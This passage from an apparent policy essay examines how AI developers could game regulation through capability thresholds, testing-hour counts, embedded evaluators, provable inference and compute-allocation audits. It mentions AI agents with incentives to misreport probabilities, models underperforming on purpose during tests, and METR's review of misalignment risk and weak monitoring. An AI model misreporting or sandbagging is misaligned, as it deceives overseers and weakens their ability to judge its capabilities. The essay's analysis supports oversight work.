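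*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates the problem with hard cut-offs in another setting, where AI agents report probabilities and a platform selects those with the highest reports. With the cut-off alone, every agent that could cross it by misreporting had an incentive to do so. Adding a penalty based on the square of the error reduced the share with that incentive from 100% to 28%. Some agents still had an incentive because the penalty for a small misreport is very small, while crossing the cut-off still brings the full reward.

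Bank regulators turned to averages because banks were shrinking for a few days at year-end. Averages are less useful for AI capability, which doesn't rise and fall with the time of year. If a new model raises a company's index from 60 to 80, the company's twelve-month average takes six months to reach 70, which is a long delay for a warning. Averaging also doesn't correct for weak elicitation if the developer tests just as badly every month. Averaging works better for quantities that a company can change from week to week, such as its use of computing power.

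### Are moving thresholds harder to game?

Mehta argues that fixed thresholds encourage companies to manoeuvre around them and that moving thresholds are "harder to pace releases against". The paper contains no experiments, and whether the claim is true depends on what moves the threshold.

A threshold that rises on a published timetable is as easy to game as a fixed one, because the developer knows its value on every date. The developer may even be able to wait instead of gaming the index. If a trigger of 70 rises by 14 points a year, a model with an index of 72 will be below it in less than two months.

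A threshold based on competitors' scores works better. Suppose the trigger is the average index of five leading companies plus a fixed margin. A company that lowers its own index by 1 point also lowers the trigger by 0.2, so it must lower its index by 2.5 points to fall 2 points relative to the trigger. In the running example, that raises the cost of gaming by 56%. If all five companies weaken their testing equally, none of them gets closer to escaping regulation. But the trigger no longer represents a fixed level of danger, so five models could become dangerous together without any of them setting it off.

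Mehta proposes tightening controls when capabilities across the industry grow unusually fast. This can make gaming easier, because a company that lowers its own index also lowers the average growth that tightens the rule. Suppose the trigger is 70 but drops to 66 if the five companies' indices rose by more than 14 points on average over the past year, and they rose by 14.4. With the trigger at 66, a company with a model at 69 would have to lower its index by more than 3 points to get below it. But lowering the index by just over 2 points is enough, because average growth then falls below 14 and the trigger stays at 70.

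The regulator might also move the threshold at its discretion. Developers would then have to guess where it would be, much as they would with a secret trigger.

### Standard tables and testing hours

Mehta proposes three more specific defences against gaming of effective compute-at-risk (ECAR), the product of a model's training compute, autonomy and reach. The first is a standard table of rules for rating autonomy and reach, written so that any trained evaluator would give the same ratings. The second is to publish the developer's own ECAR beside the standard one. The third is to let outside auditors check the ratings and to penalise material misreporting.

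Suppose a developer rates a model trained with 10²⁶ operations at 0.6 for autonomy and 0.3 for reach, which gives an ECAR of 1.8 × 10²⁵. With the standard table's ratings of 0.8 and 0.5, the ECAR would be 4 × 10²⁵. Anyone can see that the developer's figure is less than half the standard one. If the rules also set a floor at 72.5% of the standard figure, as banking rules do, the developer has to use 2.9 × 10²⁵.

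Publishing both figures is a simple divergence alarm, and like other such alarms, it can miss gaming when the indicators aren't independent. Both figures depend on the same training compute, so if the developer understates it, both fall together. To catch this, an auditor would have to check the underlying records as well as the ratings.

The proposal also includes a defence against weak elicitation, a count of the hours that experts spend trying to make the model misbehave:

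counted hours = hours × independence of the tester × level of access

A low total of testing hours leads to stricter controls, so a developer can't get looser ones by testing less. Mehta suggests multiplying the hours by an access factor, which would be 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it prompts. A thousand hours of prompt-only testing would then count as 200. These values are placeholders until a pilot provides better ones. The factors reward good access, but a developer could still fill the hours with unimaginative testing. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier work, which requires somebody to judge what counts as repetition.

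### A simulation of repeated audits

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports a figure to a regulator twelve times. They had EU rules for online platforms and AI systems in mind. The true figure lies between 0 and 1 and drifts at random. Each time, the firm reports a value and the size of the sample behind it, n. The auditor learns the true value in the rounds it checks, and flags a report if

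|reported − true| > ε + 1.96 × √(reported × (1 − reported) / n)

The ε is a fixed tolerance, and the last term allows for sampling error. The simulated firms use five methods of gaming:

- reporting the value from two rounds earlier
- adding 5 percentage points every time
- choosing the highest of five estimates
- shrinking the sample from 1,000 to 100 and adding 5 points when the true value is low
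- adding 5 points only in rounds that the auditor won't check

The auditor also has five policies. It can check one round, every third round, or four rounds chosen at random. It can check every third round and also reject samples smaller than 500. Or it can start with two checks and switch to checking every round once it finds a gap of more than 4 points.

Firms escape detection by misreporting when nobody checks or by offering weak evidence when somebody does. If the reported value is 50% and ε is zero, the auditor tolerates a gap of about 3 points with a sample of 1,000 and nearly 10 points with a sample of 100, so a 5-point lie passes with the smaller sample. A minimum sample size fixes this, but it doesn't stop firms from misreporting when nobody checks. Escalating after a suspicious result doesn't catch a firm that knows the schedule, because the firm reports honestly at every planned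 check and so never triggers the escalation.

A random schedule that the auditor keeps private does work against that firm. With four checks in twelve rounds, a firm that lies in three rounds has about a 25% chance that none of those three is checked. Secrecy is more useful here than it was for weights, because the firm can't infer a fresh random draw from past results.

Burnat and Davidson call their work a synthetic stress test. They didn't fit it to data from real platforms, and the five methods don't cover everything a firm might do. The simulated firms have no profits or penalties and don't look for their best strategy, so the results can't show how often real firms would cheat or what fine would stop them. For AI capability tests, the most serious limit is that the simulated auditor always learns the truth when it checks, while a real auditor would have to elicit the model's capabilities.

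### Testers inside the companies

Gaming is easier to detect for somebody who works inside the company and can see the prompts, the settings and the abandoned runs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

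OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, which could matter if a report concerned a model about to go on sale.

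METR had shown in October what such a review can add. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing their own aims was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

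An outsider who read only the published report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. METR was at least able to say so publicly, as it was about the redactions in its November assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress. But these arrangements depend on the companies' agreement, whereas bank examiners have a legal right of access. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the access, so a regulator that relied on embedded testers would probably need to make access a legal duty.

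Broader testing also makes gaming harder, because a developer can shift its gaming to whatever the testers don't examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on industries with more mature auditing and recommends comprehensive coverage of four categories of risk.

Outside testers without such access could use cryptography to check whether the developer has given them a weaker version of the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that each answer came from it. A regulator could require a company to use the same commitment for the model it submits for testing and the model it sells, which would expose a substitution like Meta's with Llama 4.

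Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing it, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Proving 1% of a company's answers would therefore take nearly as much computing as producing all of them. Proving only a few thousand test answers would take less. The proof shows only which model answered, so it does not protect against poor prompts or a model that underperforms on purpose.

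### False reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier model developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. As enacted in 2025, it sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $100 million a day takes in that much in less than 15 minutes.

Suppose a false report lets this company avoid a two-week delay to a model that would bring in a tenth of its revenue. The report is then worth about $140 million. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, only a fine of more than $1.4 billion would make lying unprofitable. The EU's AI Act comes closer to a fine of that size. A developer of general-purpose models that gives the European Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.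 For this company, 3% is about $1.1 billion, which would make lying unprofitable if the chance of getting caught were at least 13%.

Whistleblowers can raise the chance that gaming is caught, and they may be the best source of evidence about weak elicitation. If five people know that a team deliberately stopped testing early, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. Requiring several people to sign the record of each dangerous-capability test would therefore help, even if outsiders never read most of the records.

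SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer can't retaliate against them for telling the authorities about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. However, an engineer outside the safety teams who noticed a suspicious test setting might not be protected. And if no rule specifies how hard a company must test, stopping early may not be a violation that anyone can report.

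### Auditing the use of computing power

A regulator could measure how much computing power a company uses to improve its models, which doesn't depend on eliciting what the models can do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their AI chips, classify each job by whether it contributes to more capable models, and publish the totals about every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the figures. In their example, capability work falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20% after the company slows down. The 66% includes 2% that serves customers but also produces training data.

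In the blog post presenting their plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) by about a year. They published quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

A developer under such a cap would want its capability share to look small. The simplest way would be to label capability work as something else, and the boundary is unclear enough that people could do this without lying. The plan counts any work that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer, but Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is hard to give. As a check, companies would describe about 30 projects chosen at random from outside the capability category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

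That sample is quite likely to catch hidden capability work if the descriptions are honest. In the slowed-down example, research that doesn't improve capabilities takes 11% of computing power. Suppose 1 of those 11 percentage points is really capability work that the company has hidden there, and all 30 sampled projects come from that category. The chance that at least one of them is hidden capability work is 94%. But the company writes the descriptions, and a reader would still have to recognise the capability work from them.

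Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They identify seven kinds of attack. Two of those that worry them most are using computing power outside the audited system and misclassifying capability work, both of which can happen without explicit deception. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure.

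The 6% is a projection for a kind of audit that companies have not yet adopted, not a measured error rate. It can hold only if the seven attacks include the ones companies would use, and if auditors can see enough to apply the extra measures. It also depends on what auditors count as capability work, and two honest auditors could disagree about a large project.

Even if the figure is right, its effect depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6% of the capability total, a company with a cap of 15% could reach 15.9%. If it means 6% of all computing power, the company could reach 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows. For a company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, 6% of the total is 60,000 chips. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶, so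 a hidden share that size could be enough to train a frontier model.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that an auditor must verify both that the visible computing power is used as claimed and that no more is hidden elsewhere. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the first task requires evidence about individual jobs, not just totals such as the share used for training. That argument assumes a hostile state with the best hacking abilities in the world, so auditing a domestic company might require less. Cloud providers may also be able to detect a job that has been split into small pieces to evade the auditor, using a method that Seferis and Fist propose in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*.

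Physical measurements could reduce the need to trust a company's logs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that uses a sensor to record the electric current an AI chip draws. The detector was trained only on permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including attempts to disguise it with five evasion methods. When forbidden training alternated with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within about three seconds.

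The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an auditor would need some way to combine the signals. The detector can fail without the auditor noticing if the company secretly runs training while the auditor is recording what permitted work looks like.

The experiment permitted idling and inference, which means using a finished model to produce answers. That distinction doesn't match the one in the compute plan. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference because the model attempts tasks repeatedly, so a current sensor might misclassify part of it as customer service. The sensor also can't distinguish safety research from capability research when both involve training. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*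 (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's survey of the field, reports that the technical tools for verification aren't ready to deploy as of December 2026. For now, auditors would have to rely mostly on company logs, interviews and inspections.
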